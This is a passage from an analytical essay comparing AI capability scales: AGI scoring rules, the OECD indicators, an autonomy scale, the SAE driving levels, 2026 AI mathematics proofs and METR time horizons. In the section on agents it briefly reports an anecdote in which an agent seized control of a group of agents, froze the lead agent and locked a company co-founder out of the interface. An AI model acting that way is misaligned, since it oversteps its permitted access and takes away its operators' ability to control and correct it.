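| *p* = 0, geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| *p* = −1, harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI under one rule for combining scores and at roughly zero under another. Its geometric mean of 16 also depends partly on how Fourati handled zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times larger, which would still be tiny, would have doubled GPT-5's geometric mean to about 32.

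He prefers the last row, which averages over the rules, and notes that its 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles. Two configurations of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't measure the percentage of human ability, and harder puzzles would have lowered the scores without changing how general GPT-5 is.

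The choice of rule also affects how progress looks over time. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 30% of full marks, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, while its strict geometric mean would jump from 0 to 54. Under strict rules, a developer can work for years with no visible progress and then appear to cover half the distance at once, whereas the ordinary average can make progress look smoother than it is. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029. But a total of 100% requires full marks in memory storage, where the score did not rise at all in those 29 months, so a forecaster who extrapolates the total is assuming that somebody will solve that problem.

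The figures are also old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, used their published table. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by then. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025 and probably understates what AI could do at the end of 2026, but nobody can say by how much without repeating the tests.

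### Nine separate scales

The OECD designed its AI Capability Indicators without an overall score. It published them in 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. The nine indicators cover language, creativity, vision, problem solving, social interaction, knowledge and memory, critical thinking (including about one's own thoughts), manipulation (handling objects) and robotics. Each indicator has its own five levels, each with a short description of what systems at that level do accurately and consistently. The top of each scale is full human equivalence, so "Level 5" has yet another meaning here, well short of superintelligence.

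The OECD rated the AI of the time between Level 2 and Level 3 across the scales. It called the indicators a beta version. In June 2025, *From PISA to AI*, a post on its AI policy site, said the ratings still needed updating to reflect that year's systems. The OECD planned to update the scales in early 2026. The original ratings are therefore a poor guide to the AI of late 2026.

Separate scales show an uneven profile directly. A system at Level 4 for language and Level 2 for manipulation might be a good legal assistant but a very poor plumber, and an overall "Level 3" would hide both facts. The drawback is that nine levels don't fit in a headline and don't give people a single level of AI to bet on. The nine scales also still require combining abilities, because each covers several. For example, "Knowledge, learning and memory" would put GPT-5's excellent general knowledge on the same scale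 as its lack of memory storage.

The OECD later combined the nine scales for a narrower purpose. Its 2026 AI exposure measure compares current AI with the abilities each occupation requires and summarizes the difference in an "AI Capability Gap" index. According to the OECD, the gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work. The abstract of OECD (2026) adds that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. Unlike a general level, an occupation gives a reason to count some abilities more than others. For example, physical manipulation matters far more for a plumber than for a payroll clerk.

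### Numeric gates on ten axes

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* uses two rules at once to combine abilities into a level. The scale is named after a ranking of civilizations by how much energy they can extract, and its levels run from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-5, superintelligence. Testers score a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes. A score of 0 represents a baseline, such as a well-tuned existing AI system, and 1 represents a target, such as the performance of a team of experts. The table gives the default minimum for five of the axes.

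| Axis | AAI-2, self-improving AI | AAI-3, "baby AGI" | AAI-4, full AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Self-revision | Above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Coordination | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The scale also has an overall index, a weighted geometric mean of the axes. Self-revision, a system's ability to improve itself without human help, has a weight of 1.5. Most other axes have a weight of 1, and physical action, which is optional for software, has 0.5. A system gets the highest level at which it meets every minimum and passes some audits, so the index alone doesn't determine its level. One audit checks that the system keeps most of its performance for a week while websites and software libraries change, without anyone repairing it.

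The two rules can give different results. A software agent that scored 0.95 on every axis except memory, where it scored 0.84, would have an index of about 0.94 but stay at AAI-3, because full AGI requires 0.85 for memory. A second agent that barely met every minimum would have an index of about 0.80 and qualify as full AGI, if both passed the audits. A strict weakest-result rule should work this way, but it makes the level depend heavily on the difference between 0.84 and 0.85, and the paper presents its thresholds as defaults that users may tighten.

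The index also fails to distinguish between systems at the bottom of the scale. Systems at AAI-0 and AAI-1 score zero for self-revision by definition, and one zero makes the whole index zero. A script that copies invoices therefore gets the same score as an AI agent that plans and uses tools.

Because the scale has a separate gate for self-revision, a model that outperformed every expert team in every field but never improved itself could not get past AAI-1. That may suit people who care about runaway self-improvement, but the rating would be very misleading for anyone asking what the system can do for a hospital.

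The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that an AAI-3 system eventually becomes AAI-5. One is that every axis below its minimum rises by at least some fixed amount per unit of resources the system spends. If memory is 0.15 below its minimum and rises by at least 0.01 per unit, it reaches the minimum within 15 units. The same argument covers the system's margin over human experts. The proof is valid, but its assumptions rule out plateaus, and most of the disagreement about AI progress is over whether it will plateau. The proof also gives no figure for the rate of improvement, so forecasters can't get a date from it.

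### Whether there is a single ladder

Some critics think it is a mistake to combine abilities into one level at all. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are climbing. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so in their view it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. They add that human intelligence is inseparable from having a body, needs and goals of one's own, and that a model has none of these.

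The idea that intelligence has several dimensions is much older than language models. Psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences even includes bodily skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a more recent philosophy paper, also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single linear quantity. It argues that failing at an obvious task doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a high IQ score doesn't show that it has broad abilities. If that is right, the weakest-result rule is too harsh on a system with one odd gap, and a months-long test for weak points, like the one Legg proposes, might reject a system over failures that hardly matter.

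Riemer and Peter's point about uneven abilities is a good one, and it means that people and current AI can't be ranked against each other in the partial order. Their point about bodies and needs is less relevant to capability levels, because a system could draft a better contract than a lawyer without having either.

Some systems can be ranked even without a single ladder of intelligence. A partial order still places GPT-5 above GPT-4, and it would place a system above people if the system did better on every task. Superintelligence in that demanding sense doesn't require intelligence to be one quantity. Critics can fairly object to claims that a system with an uneven profile is "halfway" to superintelligence or "smarter than a PhD", because those claims depend on a rule for combining abilities that the speaker usually hasn't mentioned.

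### What a general factor across models can show

Defenders of a single score reply that abilities may be separate in principle but mostly rise and fall together in practice. Gordienko and colleagues cite Ruan and colleagues (2024) and Hardt (2025) as evidence that benchmark results often vary along only a few dimensions, and sometimes nearly one. If one underlying number largely predicts a model's results on most benchmarks, it matters much less how those results are combined. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates one score per model from many benchmarks, depends on this pattern.

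The usual method for finding such a number is factor analysis. Researchers collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks, calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates, and look for a small number of hidden factors that would account for the correlations. In a closely related method, principal component analysis, the arithmetic is simple if every pair has the same positive correlation *r*. With *n* benchmarks, the first component then accounts for this share of the variation between models:

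(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, the share is 73%. With no correlation it is 10%, because each benchmark then accounts only for itself. A high share is therefore a finding about the models, and it means that someone who knows a model's results on a few benchmarks can predict the rest fairly well.

People also have a general factor. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor at the top of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarizes this tendency. But the human and AI factors may have different causes, so finding both doesn't show that people and models can share a scale. Among children aged four to fourteen, for example, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but shoe size isn't a useful way to estimate an adult's vocabulary. Differences in size and training could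 similarly make AI models' abilities correlate. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in training. The paper's title raises the question of whether this pattern indicates artificial general intelligence or "achievement", meaning what a system has learned as opposed to how well it can handle something new.

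Factor analysis also uses only the differences between models, so it can't detect a weakness that they all share. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 in mathematics and 10, 30 and 50 in coding, and all score zero at remembering last week's conversations. A single factor explains all the variation between them, and memory contributes nothing to it. A person who scores 30 in mathematics, 10 in coding and 95 in memory would have no single place on the models' scale, because her mathematics score puts her halfway between the first and second models, her coding score puts her level with the first, and her memory score puts her far above all three.

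GPT-4 and GPT-5 share this kind of weakness, since both score zero for memory storage. A single score can therefore work well for comparing the two models but badly for comparing either with a person. To justify comparing a model with a person, researchers would have to give people and models the same tests, as Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose, and check whether a person and a model with the same overall score also get similar results on the individual tests. GPT-5 evidently would not, because a person who scored 57% on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues could almost certainly remember something from yesterday's conversation.

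## Whether the levels come in a fixed order

When a scale numbers its levels from 1 to 5, readers tend to assume that AI systems will reach them in that order. This assumption combines three claims, which can be true or false separately:

- *Prerequisite*: a system at one level can also do what all the lower levels require.
- *Difficulty*: each level is harder to reach than the one below it.
- *Timing*: developers will reach each level later than the one below it.

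If the prerequisite claim is true, developers can't reach a level before the one below it, although they might reach both on the same day. The claims about timing and difficulty don't imply the prerequisite claim. Aeroplanes came after trains and were harder to invent, but an aeroplane can't pull forty coal wagons. A harder level also won't necessarily come later, because developers may work on it first if it is worth more money.

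Forecasters often rely on one of these claims without stating it. For example, someone who argues that Level 5 must be far off because nobody has finished Level 3 assumes that Level 3 is a prerequisite.

### The Guttman test

In the 1940s the social scientist Louis Guttman devised a way to check the prerequisite claim. On a *Guttman scale*, or cumulative scale, anyone who passes one item also passes all the easier ones. School arithmetic is roughly like this. Long division involves subtraction, so a child who can do long division can almost certainly subtract. If a set of items forms a Guttman scale, you can work out which items a child passed from how many they passed.

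To apply this to AI, testers would have to assess each system separately at every level, including levels below the one its developer claims. Five levels allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of passes and failures, and only six of them fit a Guttman scale. The table shows four imaginary systems.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes |
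| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| D | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | No |

If the tests are sound, System D alone refutes the prerequisite claim, because it reached Level 4 without Level 3. The other three systems support the claim but can't prove it, since the next system might also skip Level 3.

Test results contain errors, so researchers usually tolerate a few exceptions. Guttman's *coefficient of reproducibility* is 1 minus the share of results that would have to change for every row to fit the order. Here, changing one result out of 20 is enough, so the coefficient is 0.95, above the usual cut-off of 0.90. This measure is generous because it counts columns that can't contain an exception. All four systems pass Level 1 and fail Level 5, and without those two columns the coefficient falls to 0.92.

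Models can also fit a fixed order well because of developers' habits. If every company teaches its models to converse before it teaches them to act, all the models will show the same pattern, even if acting doesn't depend on conversation.

Some scales are Guttman scales by definition. On Google DeepMind's scale, a system that outperforms 99% of a group must also outperform 90% of it, so each level includes the ones below. This guarantees the order but doesn't show which abilities depend on which. OpenAI's levels refer to different activities, such as solving problems and inventing things, so whether they form a Guttman scale depends on how AI develops.

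### What the driving levels describe

SAE International first published its levels of driving automation in 2014, so there has been time to compare them with what carmakers did.

| Level | What the car's system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
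| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4, High Driving Automation | Does all the driving, in limited conditions, and handles failures itself | Can be a passenger |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Does the same wherever a typically skilled driver reasonably could | Can be a passenger |

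SAE International says the numbers of its driving automation levels don't indicate merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment, so a higher level isn't necessarily harder to build or later to arrive. A car also doesn't have to meet the requirements of Level 3 before it can reach Level 4. Level 3 depends on the car handing over to a person in good time, which a Level 4 driverless taxi without a steering wheel can't do.

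The standard isn't entirely consistent about whether the levels come in a fixed order. It adapted an earlier German scheme, and in describing its changes it mentions distinctions that allow "a step-wise progression through the levels". Given that wording and the numbering from 0 to 5, it is understandable that the public sees the levels as a sequence.

The levels also combine how work is divided between car and person with the conditions in which the car can drive. SAE International acknowledges that it merged the two for simplicity. As a result, some Level 4 systems are easier to build than some Level 3 systems. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on an open road has to handle rain and other drivers. Mercedes-Benz, the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for Level 3, began offering its system in Germany only in May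 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

The claim that Level 4 is harder to achieve than Level 3 is more plausible if both systems must drive on the same motorway in the same weather. The Level 4 system then has to do everything the Level 3 system does and also handle the failures that Level 3 leaves to the driver.

*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM* by researchers on human-automation interaction, criticizes the levels of driving automation for describing "who does what" instead of "how to work together". At Level 2, engineers automate what they can and leave the rest, mostly watching the road, to the driver. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep up that kind of monitoring for long, so moving up a level can make the driver's job harder. According to the article, Tom Sheridan, who originated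 levels of automation in 1978, said he never intended them as a prescription for design.

PAVE's *Safe Autonomy* also warns that the numbers are not a linear progression and that a higher one isn't necessarily safer. It proposes simpler categories based on how people use the cars.

### Carmakers that skipped a level

In 2013 Google filmed people using its self-driving cars, which then required them to take over quickly when necessary. Some fell asleep, and others stared at their phones or put on makeup, while the cars travelled at up to 56 miles per hour. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, stopped testing Level 3 and switched to full autonomy, according to CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech After Testers Literally Fell Asleep* (2017).

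Ford drew the same conclusion. Insurance Journal's *Snoozing While Cruising Argues for Full Autonomy in Vehicles* (2017) reported that Ford planned to skip Level 3 and launch cars without steering wheels or pedals in 2021. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Audi chose Level 3, with as little as ten seconds' notice for the driver to take over.

By 2026 some of these companies had changed direction. Ford, General Motors and Honda had all announced plans for Level 3, according to Carrier Management (2026). But S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reported that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series and that Stellantis had shelved its own in 2025. Mercedes-Benz also left its system out of the updated S-Class. Hindustan Times' *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech* described a plan to eventually skip Level 3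 and go to Level 4. Auto.cz disputes this, reporting that Mercedes-Benz is still working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 130 km/h and expects Level 4 in its production cars only after 2030.

Liability and cost, as well as difficulty, help explain these reversals. The driver is responsible at Level 2, but the manufacturer becomes liable at Level 3. According to a McKinsey survey cited by Carrier Management, developing a Level 3 system for motorways costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system for city streets. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for systems that until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. John Krafcik, Waymo's former chief executive, said carmakers and customers were finding that the benefits weren't worth the effort.

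The timing claim can therefore be false for commercial reasons even if the difficulty claim is true. AI developers face a similar choice. A company that sells an assistant can leave customers to check its work, but customers who buy an unsupervised agent will expect the company to answer for the agent's mistakes. Developers might sell only assistants for years after they could sell something more independent.

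### Mathematical discoveries before reliable agents

OpenAI places innovators one level above agents, and Altman expected agents to lead to innovators. The mathematics results of 2026 are the best available test of that order.

The first strong candidate for Level 4 was OpenAI's Erdős result in May. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, so the manuscripts cannot all be counted as verified discoveries.

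A more famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. His Lean proof ran to about 17 million lines, but two organizations from the Lean community certified it a day later. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent proof checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

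Computers can confirm that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, but this doesn't show that the proof is of the intended theorem. Two further tools therefore confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate covers the original hypothesis, and Alpöge also claimed a more general version.

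The certificate doesn't show how much of the invention was Claude's. Alpöge says he steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics he hadn't mastered. The Fields medalist James Maynard was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize, because its rules predate this kind of AI.

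Claude clearly aided in invention, so it meets the weaker of OpenAI's two descriptions of Level 4. It very probably also meets the stronger one, coming up with new innovations, even though a person chose the approach. Later that month, the AI blogger Zvi reported that Anthropic had proved that VP is not equal to VNP, which concerns how hard certain algebraic calculations are, and that Google was producing proofs too.

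The evidence about agents is less impressive. OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, whereas Level 3 is supposed to cover several days of action. Zvi also quotes Sy Campos, whose company ran a group of agents on GPT-6.2 Astra. One agent took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked Campos's co-founder out of the main interface. This anecdote gives no failure rate, but few people would keep using an agent that did this.

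Whether innovators arrived before agents depends on how strictly one reads each level.

| Level 3 requires | Level 4 requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for several days | Aiding one invention | AI has reached both |
| Acting for several days, reliably and without help | Producing one major invention | AI has reached Level 4 but not Level 3 |
| Acting for several days, reliably and without help | Producing inventions regularly in many fields | AI has reached neither |

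The middle row seems closest to how most people would understand the names. On that reading, innovators arrived before agents were complete, so the scale's order was wrong.

The timing claim is more accurate if each level is dated from its first appearance. Altman placed the start of Level 2 in September 2024. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, in January 2025, and the Erdős result came sixteen months later. By these dates, Levels 2, 3 and 4 began in order, but Level 4 began before anyone had finished Level 3.

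Mathematics may have been early because proofs are so easy to check. Seventeen million lines of Lean are too many for one reply, so Claude presumably worked through a very long series of steps, which takes the kind of persistence Level 3 requires. But Lean rejects a wrong step immediately. An agent that books the wrong week for a conference gets no such warning, and might go on to book hotel rooms for the same week. If this explanation is right, agents will become reliable first in work where a computer can check the result, and reaching "Level 4" in mathematics is weak evidence of how they will do elsewhere.

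Narrow systems depart further from OpenAI's order. AlphaFold can help invent a drug but can't hold a conversation, so it would pass the weak version of Level 4 and fail Level 1. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it meant the levels for general-purpose systems, although its one-line descriptions don't include that restriction.

A scale for AI scientists has a similar problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists*, require a Level 3 system to carry out physical experiments, compare it to an undergraduate or master's student, and place the creation of new knowledge at Level 4. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't carry out physical experiments would be rated Level 2, even though its proof would be new knowledge. This order might suit biology, where new ideas usually need experiments, but it doesn't suit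 mathematics.

Some parts of OpenAI's order are still plausible. Level 3 is probably a prerequisite for Level 5, because an AI that can't act reliably for days seems unlikely to be able to do the work of an organization. Level 4 probably isn't a prerequisite, because plenty of organizations never invent anything. A launderette, for example, has to answer customers, order detergent and get its machines repaired, and AI could do all of that without inventing anything. Forecasters estimating how close Level 5 is should therefore pay more attention to the reliability of agents than to whether AI can prove famous theorems.

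### "AGI is not a milestone"

Even if levels came in a fixed order, reaching one might not change much. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay published in AI as Normal Technology. They say the first nuclear weapon was a milestone because everyone could see that it had worked and it had immediate effects, and they expect neither to be true of AGI.

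Their main reason is that a technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganize, and governments have to change laws. Electricity and computing took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3% and was remarkable for how long it lasted.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people let it do. An AI that could run a hospital has no power over one until somebody gives it access to the records, the staff and the money. They therefore reject the idea that people inevitably lose control once capability passes a certain point.

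The same distinction complicates definitions of AGI. Whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work depends partly on the world around it. For example, an AI can't do a medical researcher's job if society doesn't let it run trials on patients. Laboratory tests can't settle the question, and by the time AI is used widely enough to settle it, the answer is no longer a forecast. Definitions based on benchmarks avoid this problem, but they encourage developers to build systems that do well on the benchmark and may not be useful for anything else.

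Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's declaration of AGI should have no implications for businesses or policymakers. This is a little too strong, since Microsoft's contract with OpenAI attached consequences to such a declaration. But those consequences were contractual, and they don't show that AI changes abruptly at AGI.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is now dated. They noted that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel, although the task seems trivial. In November 2026 Zvi reported that purchases through AI agents had grown 80-fold in three months, as agents became helpful enough for ordinary customers. This suggests that adoption can be fast once a product is reliable. But the growth started from a tiny base, and Zvi thought the purchases were still too small to affect the overall economy, so this isn't much evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's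 expectation that the process will take decades.

### The case for a threshold in AI research

The level most likely to have abrupt effects is the automation of AI research. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, recommends that people who expect a sudden change name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. One of her examples is fully automated AI research, because AI could then speed up its own development.

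Arithmetic alone gives some reason to expect a threshold here. Suppose AI does part of a project almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project goes twice as fast if AI does half the work, ten times as fast if it does 90%, and a hundred times as fast if it does 99%. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Going from 90% to 99% adds far more speed than going from zero to 90%, so a steady rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in pace as AI's share of the work approaches 100%.

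Experiments also limit the pace of research. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for them to run, completely automating everything else makes the project at most five times faster. Narayanan and Kapoor list other bottlenecks, including computing power, cost, and real-world data collection. They also suspect that researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas and neglect the ones that would lead to breakthroughs.

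Narayanan develops the point about real-world data in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra. He thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organizations, which takes time. Cotra asks what would happen if AI became better at transferring skills from areas where data is easy to collect.

AI research may be one of the areas where Narayanan's speed limit is weakest. An AI developer can use its own tools without having to persuade a hospital to buy them or wait for a regulator to approve them. OpenAI's researchers already use agents routinely. Slow adoption elsewhere might delay the economic effects by decades without delaying the next model much.

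AI as Normal Technology is closer to the opposing view than its title suggests. It concedes that recursive self-improvement could be possible and could have some abrupt effects, and it calls for early warning systems. It objects that definitions of AGI don't capture this, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or the reverse. The same objection applies to OpenAI's five levels, none of which refers to AI research. A company could fully automate its AI research while its agents were still bad at running a small business, so someone watching for Level 5 could miss the more important event.

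### What numbered levels are good for

Levels can be useful without predicting anything. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), written for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits the standard with giving engineers common terms while they were still learning how the technology worked. An engineer and a regulator, for example, have to agree on what Level 3 means before they can argue about whether it is safe. Later versions of the standard also paid more attention to the people in the car.

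In *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, Eliot (2020) bases a seven-level scale for legal software on SAE's, which he calls a "gold standard". He argues that levels would help law firms compare products and spot exaggerated claims by vendors. One of his ten criteria for a good scale is "logical progression", although SAE International disclaims any such progression in its own scale.

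For these purposes, a level has to specify what people can rely on a system to do. A law firm that buys "Level 3" software wants to know whether the software can work on a contract unattended overnight, and doesn't care whether Level 4 was easier to build. The order also matters for planning, because a company that schedules its preparations for Level 4 after those for Level 3 could be unprepared if Level 4 comes first. The designers of a scale should therefore say which of the three ordering claims they are making and publish any results that contradict those claims.

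SAE International also requires anyone describing a driving feature at levels 1 to 4 to give both its level and the conditions in which it works. AI developers could do the same. "Level 3 for repairing software that has automated tests, on jobs that take a person up to four hours" is clumsy, but a hospital's billing department could tell from it that the system hasn't yet been shown to handle a month of disputed invoices.

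## Continuous scores as an alternative to levels

A system can be placed on a continuous scale instead of assigned a level, for example by the length of job it can handle, such as four hours. People then don't have to agree on where one level ends and the next begins, and a small improvement appears as a small change in the number. They can still misread a continuous score by assuming that equal differences in the score are equal differences in capability.

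Three such scores were prominent in 2026. METR publishes the time horizon, the research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and OpenAI has proposed that the industry track log-perplexity.

| Score | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | An AI agent's successes and failures on tasks that people have timed | The length of task at which the agent succeeds, for example, half the time |
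| ECI | Many models' results on about 50 benchmarks | A number of points for each model |
| Log-perplexity | The probabilities a model gives to the correct next piece of text | The model's average error, where lower is better |

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses experts' estimates for some tasks that lack reliable times. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and checks the attempts for cheating.

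METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *P*, from the length of the task, *t*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*α*)

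The number *α* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

The two horizons can be far apart. On METR's first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points imply an *α* of about 0.58, which means halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That figure is a rough extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. But it suggests that a model with a 50% horizon of several hours is dependable only on much shorter tasks.

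A model with a 50% success rate can succeed at some tasks every time and fail at others every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them.

The table gives the 50% horizons of some leading models. Most figures are rounded values from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

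| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

### Where the time horizon breaks down

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its time horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, Lee notes. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

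METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and as of 6 October METR's log showed no update since May. METR has continued to work on better benchmarks and published a report about them in November, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

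The measurement ceiling matters for any rule based on the time horizon. One critic of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold would halt development at a two-month horizon. That is about 340 working hours, roughly twenty times the longest horizon that METR's 2026 tasks could measure reliably.

The choice of tasks also affects the results for weaker models. According to METR (2026), enlarging the task set in January raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered the estimate for GPT-4, although most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error.

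METR's time horizon clearly reflects something other than capability, because it can fall when a model does better. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on whether AI capability has a natural unit, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls by about 25% if you edit the data so that it passes all the short tasks it failed. The short tasks come from a separate benchmark, on which success depends less steeply on task length, and METR fits one curve to all the tasks. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks.

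METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores them, none involves dealing with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks, and found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

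Naam compared the benchmark with real research tasks inside two AI companies. After allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, he estimates that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure.

However, the two kinds of figure measure task length differently. METR's times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week, and an employee who knows the code might be ten times faster. A task that counts as four hours for METR could therefore take an OpenAI researcher 24 minutes. This difference explains most of the gap at OpenAI but leaves a larger unexplained gap at Google. The comparison also involves different models and ways of judging success, so it is better evidence that the benchmark overstates AI capability than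 of the size of the overstatement.

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not measure capability. Hours have a true zero, so a ten-hour horizon is twice as long as a five-hour one, but that doesn't mean it reflects twice the capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, those three months would have brought more progress than all previous AI development. Hardly anybody believes this, so most people who use the chart implicitly treat equal multiples of the horizon, such as doublings, as equal steps in capability. This convention is reasonable, but METR's data can't show that it is right.

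In July 2026, METR introduced a measure with no pass mark, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. The measure avoids the shortage of long tasks because an agent can always try to make training faster, but METR has so far applied it to only one kind of work.

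### How the ECI links different benchmarks

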